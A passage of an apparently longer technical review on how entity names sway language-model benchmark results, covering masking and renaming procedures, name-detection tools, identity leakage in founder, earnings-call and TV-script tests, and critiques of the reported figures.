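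A longer list worked better against the lookup. Padding the list to 60 names lowered the lookup's score from 0.92 to 0.74, while GPT-5.6 Luna and its larger sibling Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07. Much like adding clubs to the Messi passage, this makes simple matching less effective because there are more plausible things to match.

### Labels that contradict their descriptions

Matching is easiest to detect when the name and the evidence point to different answers. Several studies from autumn 2026 set up such conflicts in typed decision models, small models that choose from a fixed list of options and write no text. The names in these studies are the options' short category labels, such as "billing" or "yes", not people's names. Each label comes with a description of what the option means. The two usually agree, and Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) observe in *Labels Override Definitions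 in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* that this makes the difference between them easy to overlook.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the descriptions of "yes" and "no" and wrote the new meanings into the question. A model that follows the descriptions should then change the word it answers with but keep the same decision. Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, changed its decision on 76.9% of 1,200 questions. When the labels were 0 and 1, the swap changed only 6.5% of decisions. Using random strings of letters and digits as labels also caused few problems, so the ordinary meanings of "yes" and "no" misled the model.

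Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, looked inside Laya to see how this happens. They used 951 synthetic questions, such as which department should handle a customer's message. For the conflict test, they moved each label to the next option's description, so the correct description had the wrong label. For example, "billing" might appear beside the description of a technical fault. Laya chose the option with the originally correct label on 52.7% of the questions and the option with the correct description on 29.8%.

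Laya scores each option at a special marker token placed in front of it. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to the tokens of its own label, so label information could not reach the marker directly. Blocking this attention in all 28 layers cut the share of answers that followed the label from 52.7% to 14.1%, while accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 69.9% to 68.5%. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 alone lowered the share to 26.0%, so most of the direct transfer happened in the middle of the network, although the researchers had predicted the first third.

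Deleting all the descriptions made just as little difference to accuracy on the original questions, which was 69.6%. Accuracy fell to 17.0% only when the researchers both deleted the descriptions and blocked the labels. Laya could therefore answer the original questions about equally well from either the labels or the descriptions, and its accuracy did not show which it was using. Zhang and Li's proof about single runs on unaltered data predicts this ambiguity.

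Neutral labels do not always make a test fairer. A label can mislead a model, but in other sets of options it can carry information that the description leaves out. Replacing the labels with letters lowered Laya's accuracy by only 1.8 points on the questions in *Deneb-Vritra*, but Sun and colleagues found that it fell from 56.4% to 27.8% on 683 questions with three to sixteen options. On another set of questions, Azizi and colleagues found that renaming the options to A and B raised accuracy by 15.1 points.

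Training could break the habit of matching, but only with the right examples. Khan and colleagues trained further versions of Laya on 2,818 synthetic examples. For some versions, they added copies of the examples with the labels changed.

| Extra copies in training | Answers that follow the label in a conflict |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| Letters, numbers or random strings as labels | 51.6% |
| Labels moved on to other descriptions | 6.8% |
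| A mixture of both kinds | 10.9% |

Training with neutral labels hardly helped. Only copies in which the label was wrong taught the model not to rely on it. The model trained with neutral labels scored 86.8% when the test also used letters as labels, so it could use the descriptions, but it went back to following the labels once they were meaningful again. A good score on a masked benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when the names are present.

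Training with the mixture also did not fully solve the problem. A similar model, trained with the mixture on only two of the four sets of categories, followed the label on 9.2% of conflicts in those two sets and 27.3% in the other two. Khan and colleagues also blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of the model trained with the mixture on all four sets. On a sample of 320 conflicts, the share of answers that followed the label rose from 11.2% to 55.9%. The model was still using the labels, but the descriptions had been outweighing them. All of these results come from one small model and synthetic questions with short, familiar categories, so the percentages may be quite different in a large chatbot.

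## How names are removed, and how identity leaks back

To measure how much a model's score depends on real names, a test-maker needs a second version of the test that differs only in its names. This version is hard to produce because software misses some names and hides words that the question needs, and a capable model can often identify the hidden person from the remaining details.

### The procedure on the Messi question

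For a single test item, the procedure has eight steps.

1. List every person, organisation, place and product named in the passage, the question, the answer options and the answer key.
2. For each one, collect the other ways the text refers to it, such as surnames, nicknames, abbreviations, titles and descriptions.
3. Give each entity one placeholder or one substitute name, whatever its spelling, and assign any letters at random.
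4. Replace every form of every name throughout the item, longest first, so that "Inter Miami" goes before "Miami".
5. Check that the altered passage still leads to exactly one answer.
6. Give the item to the model.
7. Use the stored mapping to turn placeholders in the model's answer back into real names.
8. Grade the answer against the original key.

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) automated a similar procedure in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. Their software stores the mapping and restores the real names before grading, but none of the six stages they list checks that the altered question still has an answer.

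A passage written the way newspapers write shows where the trouble starts.

> Lionel Messi left Barcelona for Paris Saint-Germain in 2021, after 17 years in the first team. Leo won two league titles with PSG. In 2023 the Argentine captain moved to Inter Miami. Which club did Messi join after Barcelona?

A program that looks for names should find Messi and the three clubs. The test-maker then has to add "Leo" and "PSG" as aliases. With one mapping for all of them, the item becomes:

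> Player A left Club D for Club B in 2021, after 17 years in the first team. Player A won two league titles with Club B. In 2023 the Argentine captain moved to Club C. Which club did Player A join after Club D?

A model that answers "Club B" gets full marks, because the mapping turns Club B back into Paris Saint-Germain. But the text still contains "the Argentine captain". A search for names misses this phrase because it contains no personal name, yet any model that knows football can use it to identify Player A. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) gives a clearer example, a passage from Abraham Lincoln's Wikipedia article in which a blank replaces his name but the words before it, "The 16th president of the United States", remain.

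The test-maker can replace "the Argentine captain" with "Player A", but that edit would ruin a question about which country the player represents. Other phrases need similar decisions. "Barcelona" is a city as well as a club, and replacing every "Messi" with "Player A" would turn the name of his father, Jorge Messi, into "Jorge Player A".

The dates are also a clue, since few footballers leave a club in 2021 after 17 years and move again in 2023. Subtracting 30 from every year would keep the order and length of the spells, so the reasoning would stay the same. The 17-year spell would still be a clue, though, and changing its length would create a new question.

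A less obvious weakness of step 7 is that a model gets full marks if it recognises Player A and answers "Paris Saint-Germain", which matches the original key. To check whether the masking worked, graders should count such answers separately, because a real name that appears nowhere in the masked item can only have come from the model's memory or a search.

The mapping must also cover anything the model can look up. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has models trade Chinese shares on past prices. Each share keeps one alias throughout a run and gets a new one in the next, so a model cannot piece identities together over time. When the model requests data on an alias, software translates the alias into the real share code, fetches the figures and puts the alias back before the model sees them. It also hides the calendar dates.

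### Finding every name

Most benchmarks are too large to edit by hand, so removing names depends on software that can find them. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared such tools on simple résumés. Fixed search patterns missed every name that had not been supplied in advance, while tools that recognise names from context caught all of them.

Results on harder documents are much worse. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five existing tools on synthetic documents in Russian and British English. On the final set of 1,000 documents per language, the best tool left at least one complete piece of personal data visible in 61% of the Russian documents and 58% of the English ones. Beskorovainyi also wrote a competing tool, but published the test files and decision rules before running any tests.

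Language models also miss names, especially rare ones. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, and put them into short texts that do not make it obvious that a person is meant. Twelve models found 20 to 40% fewer of these names than of common American first names. A model may, for instance, mistake a person called Albanir for the country Albania.

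The software that Deußer and colleagues used finds just over 91% of what it should hide. In one of their published examples, an economics question, it replaced "United States" with a placeholder but left "U.S." unchanged a line later, so a reader can't tell that the two refer to the same country. In another, a medical question about a patient and his wife who had been trying for a baby, the software mistook "his wife" for a name and replaced it with "Azalea Kahler".

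Putting names back can also fail. Russian surnames change their endings with the grammar of the sentence, and Beskorovainyi's tool restored only 94.6% of name placeholders in Russian, against a target of 99%, mostly because it produced wrong forms of surnames. A grader that requires an exact match would mark answers with these errors wrong even if the model had reasoned correctly.

### Six ways to hide a name

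Masking and name replacement both keep different people distinct. Other techniques hide more information or leave more in place, as the sentence "Messi left Barcelona for Paris Saint-Germain" shows.

| Technique | Result | Can a reader tell the clubs apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Player A left Club D for Club B | Yes |
| Name replacement | Tomás Vidal left CD Marena for AS Corval | Yes |
| Random strings | Xq7Lm left Rb2Tz for Hk9Wp | Yes |
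| Partial hiding | Me\*\*\* left Ba\*\*\*\*\*\*\* for Pa\*\*\* | Usually |
| Generalisation | [PLAYER] left [CLUB] for [CLUB] | No |
| Redaction | [REDACTED] left [REDACTED] for [REDACTED] | No |

Deußer and colleagues tested all of these except name replacement on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One of their three tests was MuSR, a set of invented stories that require several steps of reasoning. The model scored 0.73 on the original stories, 0.70 with masking, 0.58 with generalisation and 0.52 with redaction. Random strings and partial hiding did about as well as masking or slightly worse, although partial hiding greatly lowered the score on a test of retrieved documents.

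The ranking makes sense because a reader who sees the same blank for every suspect in a story can't work out who did what, even with careful reasoning. Part of the loss may come from grading, however, since nobody can map "[REDACTED]" back to a particular name and the grading software checks answers against the original names. The gap between masking and the original stories is too small to mean much. In their main experiment, Deußer and colleagues report that the same model scored 0.70 on the original stories, which is also its score with masking.

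Masking shows what kind of thing a name stands for, but random strings remove that information. "Player A" is obviously a person, while "Xq7Lm" could be a person, a club or a city unless the rest of the sentence makes it clear. Partial hiding, by contrast, removes too little. It leaves so much of a famous name in place that it is hardly suitable for testing whether a model relies on recognising the name.

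Name replacement produces the most natural text. According to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), a substitute has to stay the same throughout a document and match the original's type, so that a Chinese name is not replaced with an American one. A rare substitute may be harder for a model to handle, and a common one may belong to somebody famous.

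Deußer and colleagues put a short or a long notice before the masked questions, saying that some context might be missing and asking for the best possible answer. Neither produced a consistent improvement. This is compatible with Wang and Song's finding that one sentence stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from filling gaps with facts about celebrities. Their sentence specified which facts to disregard, while a notice about missing names cannot restore the information the names would have given the model.

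### Eleven benchmarks with the names masked

In their main experiment, Deußer and colleagues ran five models on 6,210 samples from eleven benchmarks, first as written and then masked. They left out mathematics and programming because those questions rarely contain personal data. The table gives the change in each model's score, in points out of 100, and the average number of names and other masked items per sample, counting repeats.

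| Benchmark | Items hidden | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.8 | +2 | 0 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.0 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.7 | −4 | −1 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| EQ-Bench (emotions) | 17.3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 52.4 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −4 |
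| WMT 2014 (translation) | 4.2 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 2.5 | −5 | −3 | −3 | −7 | −4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.4 | −8 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −10 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 67.5 | 0 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| RGB (retrieved documents) | 79.5 | −48 | −22 | −35 | −24 | −44 |
| TruthfulQA (popular errors) | 12.7 | −1 | +6 | +8 | +1 | +5 |

All five models date from 2024, and several generations have followed them, so the pattern across benchmarks is more useful than the sizes of these changes, which are weak evidence about current systems.

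The small drops in score on ARC and HellaSwag are expected because their questions contain, on average, fewer than one item to hide. But the number of names does not explain the other results. MuSR has nearly as many names as RGB, yet its scores hardly changed, and Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of a drop and the number of names or the length of the text. One likely reason is that MuSR's characters are invented, so their names serve only to tell them apart, which a label like "Person 3" does equally well.

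In RGB, a model must answer a question from several retrieved documents, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. The paper gives the drops as 30 to 60 points for most models in one place and 22 to 47 in another, but the scores it lists show drops of 22 to 48. RGB alone accounts for about half or more of every model's average loss over the eleven benchmarks.

Deußer and colleagues conclude that the test depends on specific information about the entities. They may be right, but a question about a document should still be answerable when the masking is consistent, as many of the CNN questions were when codes replaced the names. An RGB sample contains about 35 different names, so software that misses 9% of them would leave roughly three visible. If it hides a name in one document but misses it in another, the name no longer links the two documents. Errors in turning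 placeholders back into names could also lower the score. None of the paper's five worked examples comes from RGB, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. Four of the five models did better with the names masked, by up to 8 points, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.61 to 0.60. Gemma's 1-point gain could easily be chance on 500 questions, but Llama's 8-point gain probably is not. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names trigger false associations from training, which masking interrupts. If they are right, a familiar name can lower a score as well as raise it.

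The paper also reports that masking lowers the scores of more capable models more, with Qwen losing 6.9 points on average and Teuken only 2.3. But Teuken scored zero on ARC and almost zero on HellaSwag before masking, so its scores on those benchmarks could hardly fall. All five models lost between 8 and 11% of their original scores, which gives little reason to think that the better models relied more heavily on names.

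### Questions that masking breaks

An ARC question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the right option is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. The software replaced "Earth" with LOC-1 and "Sun" with LOC-2 but left "Moon" alone, and the model switched from the right option to the one in which LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. Deußer and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding key entities can make the answer impossible to identify. That slightly overstates this case, because a patient reader could work out that only the right option can describe a solar eclipse. But the question is now a puzzle about what the placeholders mean, when a science test for schoolchildren is supposed to measure what they know about things like the Earth and the Sun. These names are also not personal data.

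Another question asks which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Hiding "Europe" made it unanswerable, and the model replied with a placeholder of its own, "COUNTRY NAME". An economics question gives the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today. The software hid both amounts, although neither is a name, so nobody could tell whether the euro had risen. The model assumed that a euro cost more dollars than the day before, but wrongly concluded that the euro had lost value.

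Some changes in score come from grading. On a question about the mass and weight of a Mars rover, the model chose option D both times. It got full marks when it wrote only "D", but none when it also wrote out the option's text. In the medical question about the patient and "Azalea Kahler", the software hid three of the four answer options. The model said it could not tell what they meant and leaned towards option A, the only one it could read. It received full marks, although the answer key lists C. Deußer and colleagues describe this as a coincidental improvement, but the printed answer is wrong.

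A person who checked the altered items would have caught most of these. If a test is too large to check in full, checking a random sample would at least give an estimate of how many items the software has broken.

### Recognising founders without their names

Removing every name can still fail to hide someone's identity if the remaining details fit only one person. Models with web access are good at identifying people from such details. Lermen and Carlini (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched up to 68% of pseudonymous online accounts to the right people, with nine out of ten matches correct.

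*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the careers of 9,000 company founders. A model reads about a founder's education and earlier jobs and predicts whether the new company will succeed, which mostly means a sale or stock-market listing above $500 million. A model that recognises the founder can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. To test for this recognition, the researchers asked two models to name 300 successful founders from several versions of their profiles.

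| Version of the profile | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | DeepSeek-R1, without |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's name hidden; companies, universities and dates visible | 77.0% | 17.2% |
| Companies and universities also hidden; earlier company sales and listings added | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| University's world ranking added, in broad bands | 15.4% | 2.3% |
| Exact university ranking instead of bands | 12.7% | not reported |
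| Final version: exact ranking, lengths of jobs in bands | 15.1% | 1.3% |

Hiding only the founder's name did almost nothing to stop a model with web search from identifying the founder. Most of the improvement came from hiding employers and universities. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues advertise a reduction of more than 90%, but that figure is for the model without web search. With web search, the reduction was about 80%, and the model could still name roughly one in seven successful founders.

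Exact university rankings seemed to protect founders better than broad bands. The proposed explanation is that models looked up current rankings and were misled because these did not match the ones in the profiles. But the difference is only 2.7 points and may be due to chance, since a figure of about 15% from 300 profiles has a standard error of about 2 points.

The researchers removed company names, locations and dates, and grouped the values of earlier sales and listings into ranges. They merged 314 industry labels into 61 groups of at least ten founders each and replaced job dates with durations, such as "2–3 years". They also dropped any founder whom a model had identified at least twice. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 model had identified a founder in under two minutes from a profile with no personal or company names. It could do so because the profile mentioned work at a consumer genomics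 company worth more than $3 billion and at a smaller company that made equipment for DNA analysis.

Such measures suit some questions better than others. A model can make a prediction about a founder without exact dates, but it needs them to work out where Suárez was playing when Messi joined Paris Saint-Germain, because the lengths of the players' spells alone don't show which ones overlap.

The predictions got worse as the profiles became more anonymous. When only the founder's name was hidden, 45.8% of the founders GPT-4o picked as successes had succeeded, compared with 29.1% in the final version. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of this difference than the lost career details do, but both changed at once. They also mention that models are about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders as successful ones. Any remaining recognition is therefore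 a clue that the founder succeeded.

### Recognising companies from masked texts

Finance researchers have a similar problem when they ask a model to predict share prices from old news. The model may remember what happened next, so they often mask the company and the date. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether masking works with earnings calls, in which a company's managers present the latest results to investors. They took chief executives' opening statements from 2006 to 2023, had a language model replace names, numbers, places and dates, and asked GPT-4o to name the company.

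The model named Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and was right in at least 85% of calls for each of the other four technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla). For samples of large, medium-sized and small companies, it was right in 65.8%, 40.8% and 30.9% of calls. It identified dates less often, giving the correct quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls but for fewer than 7% of those of any other giant.

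One of the statements came from Ethan Allen, a furniture company. The masked text mentions wholesale backlogs, design centres, a large order held up at the customer's request and a recent change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company, quarter and year. No single detail identifies Ethan Allen, but few companies fit all of them.

Masked companies are harder to identify from shorter texts. When GPT-4o saw at least ten masked headlines from the same month, it named the seven giants correctly 70.0% of the time. From a single headline, it correctly named companies in the largest tenth 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that this is five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Masking may therefore hide a name fairly well in a one-sentence test question, but not in a page-long passage.

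GPT-4o named 28.6% of the companies from monthly headlines published after its knowledge cutoff, against 21.1% from earlier ones, although the later sample was small and may have contained different companies. The model could not have seen the later headlines in training, so it must have recognised the companies from what it knew about their business, which is entity knowledge and not contamination.

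*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary placeholders with a more thorough kind of masking, using earnings calls from after the model's cutoff. In the thorough version, one model masks the text and another tries to identify the company and the date. If it succeeds, the first model rewrites the sentences and the second tries again, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o mini could name 66.88% of the companies after ordinary masking and 9.04% after thorough masking.

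The second figure makes the masking look somewhat better than it is, because the procedure keeps rewriting a text until a test of this kind fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used masking based on the same earlier work, and the larger GPT-4o still recognised 31 to 66% of ordinary companies. Their texts came from before the model's cutoff, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, test-makers should probably try to identify the masked items with a model at least as strong as the ones under test.

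The extra rewriting can also remove information needed to interpret the news. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology firm. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees." Lopez-Lira and colleagues see a general conflict between hiding a firm's identity and keeping a headline useful for prediction. A masked headline about a smartphone maker with weak Chinese demand in late 2018 still points to Apple, and making it vague enough to hide Apple would make it useless for prediction.

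They also set out what masking would have to achieve. Let *M* be the model and *M<sub>t</sub>* an imaginary copy whose training stopped at date *t*. For a masked question *Q* about that date, the masking is valid only if

answer(*M*, *Q*) = answer(*M<sub>t</sub>*, *Q*),

so that later knowledge makes no difference, and if the model's accuracy on the masked questions is above a simple baseline. Without the second condition, a poor score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the masking removed too much. Nobody has the imaginary copy, so researchers try to identify the masked company instead. If the model can name it, the masking has failed. If it cannot, the masking may still have failed, because the model can use what it remembers about the industry or the economy at the time without knowing which company it is reading about.

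Masking works much better when models see no text. The trading benchmark by Zhu and colleagues shows them only figures derived from prices and trading volumes. Ten models tried to identify 200 masked combinations of share and date. None got both right more than 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the share and a margin of seven trading days. The best model still included the right share among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, whereas five random guesses among the 300 shares in the index would succeed only 1.7% of the time. Because the figures come from the real price history, a model that could search price records might match them exactly.

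## Accuracy with and without character names in stories and dialogue

A language model has probably seen the scripts of a series like *Friends* in training, along with years of quizzes and fan discussion about its characters. In tests made from such scripts, replacing the characters' names can cut accuracy by more than half or hardly change it. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the test supplies the facts that the model would otherwise recall from the names.

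### Six tasks with new names

Jiang and Ferraro reported the largest falls. They took six existing tests of character understanding and kept each one's scoring method:

- **Speaker guessing:** say which television character speaks each line of a scene.
- **Coreference:** find the words in a film script that refer to the same character.
- **Question answering:** pick out the phrase in a *Friends* scene that answers a question.
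- **Summaries:** summarise a television episode.
- **Culprit detection:** find every mention of the culprit in an episode of the crime drama *CSI*.
- **Personality:** choose the trait that a character shows in a passage from a classic novel.

They then gave the main characters Chinese names, so that Monica in *Friends* became Bojing and Joey became Cuixia. The table shows the scores, out of 100, of three models from 2024 with the original names and with the new ones.

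| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guessing | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Coreference | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Question answering | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summaries | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Culprit detection | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

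All 18 scores fell, by between 2.8 and 46.2 points. The paper gives the largest fall as 45.2% in its abstract and 45.8% in its introduction, but GPT-4o's two scores on speaker guessing differ by 46.2 points, or 59% of the original score.

Jiang and Ferraro suggest that speaker guessing and culprit detection rely on direct links between cues and names, while personality questions depend more on a character's motives. GPT-4o and DeepSeek fit this account, since each lost only 4 points on personality, but Llama lost 16, its second-largest fall. The personality test may have had only 50 questions, since all its scores are even numbers, and a 4-point fall would then amount to two questions.

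Part of the drop in summary scores may come from the metric, ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. A summary about "Bojing" loses points if the reference still uses "Monica", even if the model understood the episode.

The *CSI* test renamed investigators, such as Gil Grissom, but not the culprits. A model that knows Grissom is an investigator can rule him out as the murderer, but it may have to consider "Jingbo" as a suspect. Renaming could therefore lower the model's accuracy even if it hadn't memorised any episodes.

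### What speaker guessing requires

*TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the speaker-guessing test to measure knowledge of the characters. Its systems received each anonymous scene along with all earlier scenes of the series, in which the speakers had their real names. In the paper's analysis, people needed the characters' history to identify the speakers in more than 60% of cases.

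In one scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, Leonard and Penny are on the stairs, and one of them asks whether it would be all right to invest in Stuart's comic book store. The speaker must be Leonard, because he discussed the investment with his friends in an earlier scene. If Leonard is renamed Bojing and the earlier scene is missing, nothing in the conversation connects Bojing with the investment, so even a careful reader could only guess who is speaking.

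Jiang and Ferraro say they gave the models a dialogue segment, and do not mention including earlier scenes. For the renamed version, they added short character descriptions written by GPT-4, such as one calling Chandler witty and self-deprecating. Such a description could help with a joke but not with the comic book store, and they found that the descriptions made little difference to accuracy. Part of the drop in speaker-guessing accuracy is therefore due to lost information, since a model given the real names could use information it had learned about the series in place of the missing scenes, but had no obvious way to do so with new names.

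The scores after renaming support this reading. GPT-4o began about 17 points ahead of the other two models, but all three ended between 29.7% and 32.0%. A random guess is right a third of the time with three candidates and a sixth with six. Jiang and Ferraro don't report the accuracy expected from guessing, but the models may have done little better than chance. Scores that low provide almost no evidence about which model reasons best.

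Question answering depends less on names because the answer is in the scene. In one *CSI* example, Grissom mentions the play *Six Degrees of Separation* to a suspect. A model asked which play he mentions can find the title in the dialogue, whatever his name is. The three models lost only 2.8 to 5.7 points on this task.

### Memory of the words or knowledge of the show?

Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drops in accuracy mainly to the loss of verbatim recall of the scripts. To measure this recall, they asked the models to name the source of each of 200 passages, about 312 words long, from 40 series, films and novels. The table gives the percentage each model identified.

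| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Other English names | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Chinese names | 40 | 24 | 32 |

They conclude that Chinese names weakened memory most in all three models, but Llama did slightly worse with placeholders. A bigger problem is that a model can pass this test without remembering any lines. In one of their examples, Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard talk to each other, and anyone familiar with *The Big Bang Theory* could name the series. The drops in accuracy in this table show that names help a model recognise a source, but that recognition could come from entity knowledge as easily as from verbatim memory.

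GPT-4o still identified 40% of the sources when the characters had Chinese names. It may have relied on memorized wording or plots, but minor characters had kept their original names, which could also reveal a source.

A second experiment kept the names and changed the instructions for guessing the speaker. GPT-4o scored 78.2% with ordinary instructions, about 77.5% when told to recall the names directly from memory, and about 70% when told to work from relationships, events and personality instead. Jiang and Ferraro take the similarity of the first two scores as a sign that the model was relying on memory even with ordinary instructions. That is plausible, but nobody checked that the model had followed either of the changed instructions, and the third score may be lower simply because the prompt was worse.

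In their results, adding instructions of the third kind to the renamed tests lowered 15 of the 18 scores and raised only two. This contradicts their statement that such instructions partly restored performance.

### The human check

Jiang and Ferraro tested whether new names made the questions harder for people too by giving three volunteers 100 multiple-choice questions, first with the original names and then with new ones.

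| Volunteer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| First, had not seen the series | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Second, had not seen the series | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Third, knew the series | 86.6% | 84.4% |

No volunteer marked any question as unsolvable, and in a separate check none thought that the new names had changed an answer or made it ambiguous. But the paper reports the results inconsistently. The main text gives the largest change as 2.2 points, while the appendix gives it as 7.2 points, lost by the volunteer who knew the series. In the table, that volunteer lost 2.2 points and the second volunteer lost 2.7. The reported score of 46.2% is also impossible on 100 equally weighted questions answered once, so some detail of the scoring is missing.

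Jiang and Ferraro conclude that any fall in a model's accuracy must come from its reliance on verbatim memory. Their check with human volunteers is too weak to support this. The volunteers had already answered every question with the original names, so they could repeat their answers in the second round. The questions also had four options each, unlike those in several of the six tasks.

The gap between the volunteers is more informative. With the original names, the one who knew the series scored 26 to 40 points higher than the other two. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap suggests that knowing the series helps people as well as models answer these questions. A model that can no longer use this knowledge might score like a newcomer to the series, even if its reasoning is sound.

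The new names may also have been misleading. Jiang and Ferraro say that they kept each character's gender, but the list of replacements for *Friends* matches one that their appendix labels "with gender swap". GPT-4's descriptions of the renamed characters used "she" for Joey and "he" for Monica. A model that treats "Cuixia" as a woman's name could make errors when a line uses "he" for the same character.

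### Polite insults in a palace drama

A newer test, from *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), handles renaming more carefully. It covers mock politeness, meaning remarks that sound polite but are hostile, in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within days. The emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child is not his. The multiple-choice questions ask what the speaker intends, what a listener privately concludes, or whether a remark is sincere, mock-polite or openly rude.

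Kang and colleagues replaced names, aliases and titles containing names, but kept the characters' ranks, relationships and dialogue. They used two language models, which were not shown the answers, to check that the meaning hadn't changed. The researchers fixed the problems they could and dropped 17 questions that still had problems or depended on a name. They then tested five models on the remaining 508 questions with two sets of new names.

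| Model | Original names | First set | Second set | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22% | 32.09% | 32.87% | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B with special training | 63.39% | 64.17% | 63.98% | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81% | 56.69% | 59.84% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50% | 52.36% | 52.95% | −3.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91% | 58.07% | 58.27% | −9.74 |

Four of the five models lost 3.54 to 9.74 points of accuracy with the new names. DeepSeek's scores on the two sets of new names differ by 3.15 points, almost as much as its average loss, so the choice of new names can matter nearly as much as removing the old ones. Qwen3.8-Max lost almost 10 points with either set. It had the highest score with the original names, but with the new ones it scored below the specially trained model and level with DeepSeek.

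The questions still contained the dialogue and the relationships, so lost information is a less likely explanation here than in speaker guessing. A model that knows the drama may remember who is plotting against whom, which would help it spot a hostile compliment. The renaming test cannot show whether that knowledge comes from the script or from other writing about the characters.

The specially trained model learned from 338 worked explanations based on expert commentary about the same drama. Its steady score suggests that it learned to use the dialogue and the relationships, but it could also have learned about the plot. Kang and colleagues kept the training episodes separate from those in a hidden test set, but the renamed questions came from the public set.

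### Whole seasons and full screenplays

Renaming has a smaller effect when the model can look up the evidence. *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), first released as DialSim and since revised, uses five seasons each of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. A model works through the scenes in order with a memory system that stores earlier dialogue and retrieves parts of it, then answers multiple-choice questions about what has happened so far.

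By default, every character has a new name, so Joey becomes John. Kim and colleagues also tested *Friends* with the original names and with the characters' names swapped, so that Joey became Monica and Monica became Joey. Averaged over three models, accuracy for each of six memory systems was 1.2 to 4.3 points higher with the original names than with the new ones, and 1.2 to 3.2 points lower with the swapped names. Swapped names are like the altered Messi passage, since a model that relies on memorized facts will tend to attach them to the wrong person.

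The questions were also designed to make memory less useful. One may ask who Rachel's boyfriend was on a particular date and list her earlier and later boyfriends among the wrong options, so knowing how *Friends* ends does not help much. For a fifth of the questions, the right answer is "I don't know" because the main character has not yet witnessed the relevant events. A model that remembers the whole series could get these wrong by using information the character doesn't have.

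Kim and colleagues also ran two checks that would have helped with speaker guessing. When they gave the models the relevant scenes and a list of facts extracted from them, accuracy was 91 to 97% even with new names, so most of the renamed questions were answerable. When they withheld the dialogue, the models scored 21.4 to 32.3%, compared with 20% expected by chance. They conclude that new names do not fully prevent models from answering from memory, although a model might also beat chance by ruling out implausible options.

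*STAGE* (2026) found a similar contrast with 151 full screenplays in English and Chinese, each paired with a version that uses invented names. The invented names also appear in the reference answers and the evidence used for grading, which avoids the problem with the summaries in Jiang and Ferraro's test. On questions that require evidence from several scenes, removing the screenplay lowered accuracy by 41.7 to 51.6 points, while changing the names had small and uncertain effects. The models needed the text, but a distinctive plot can still reveal the film after the names are changed.

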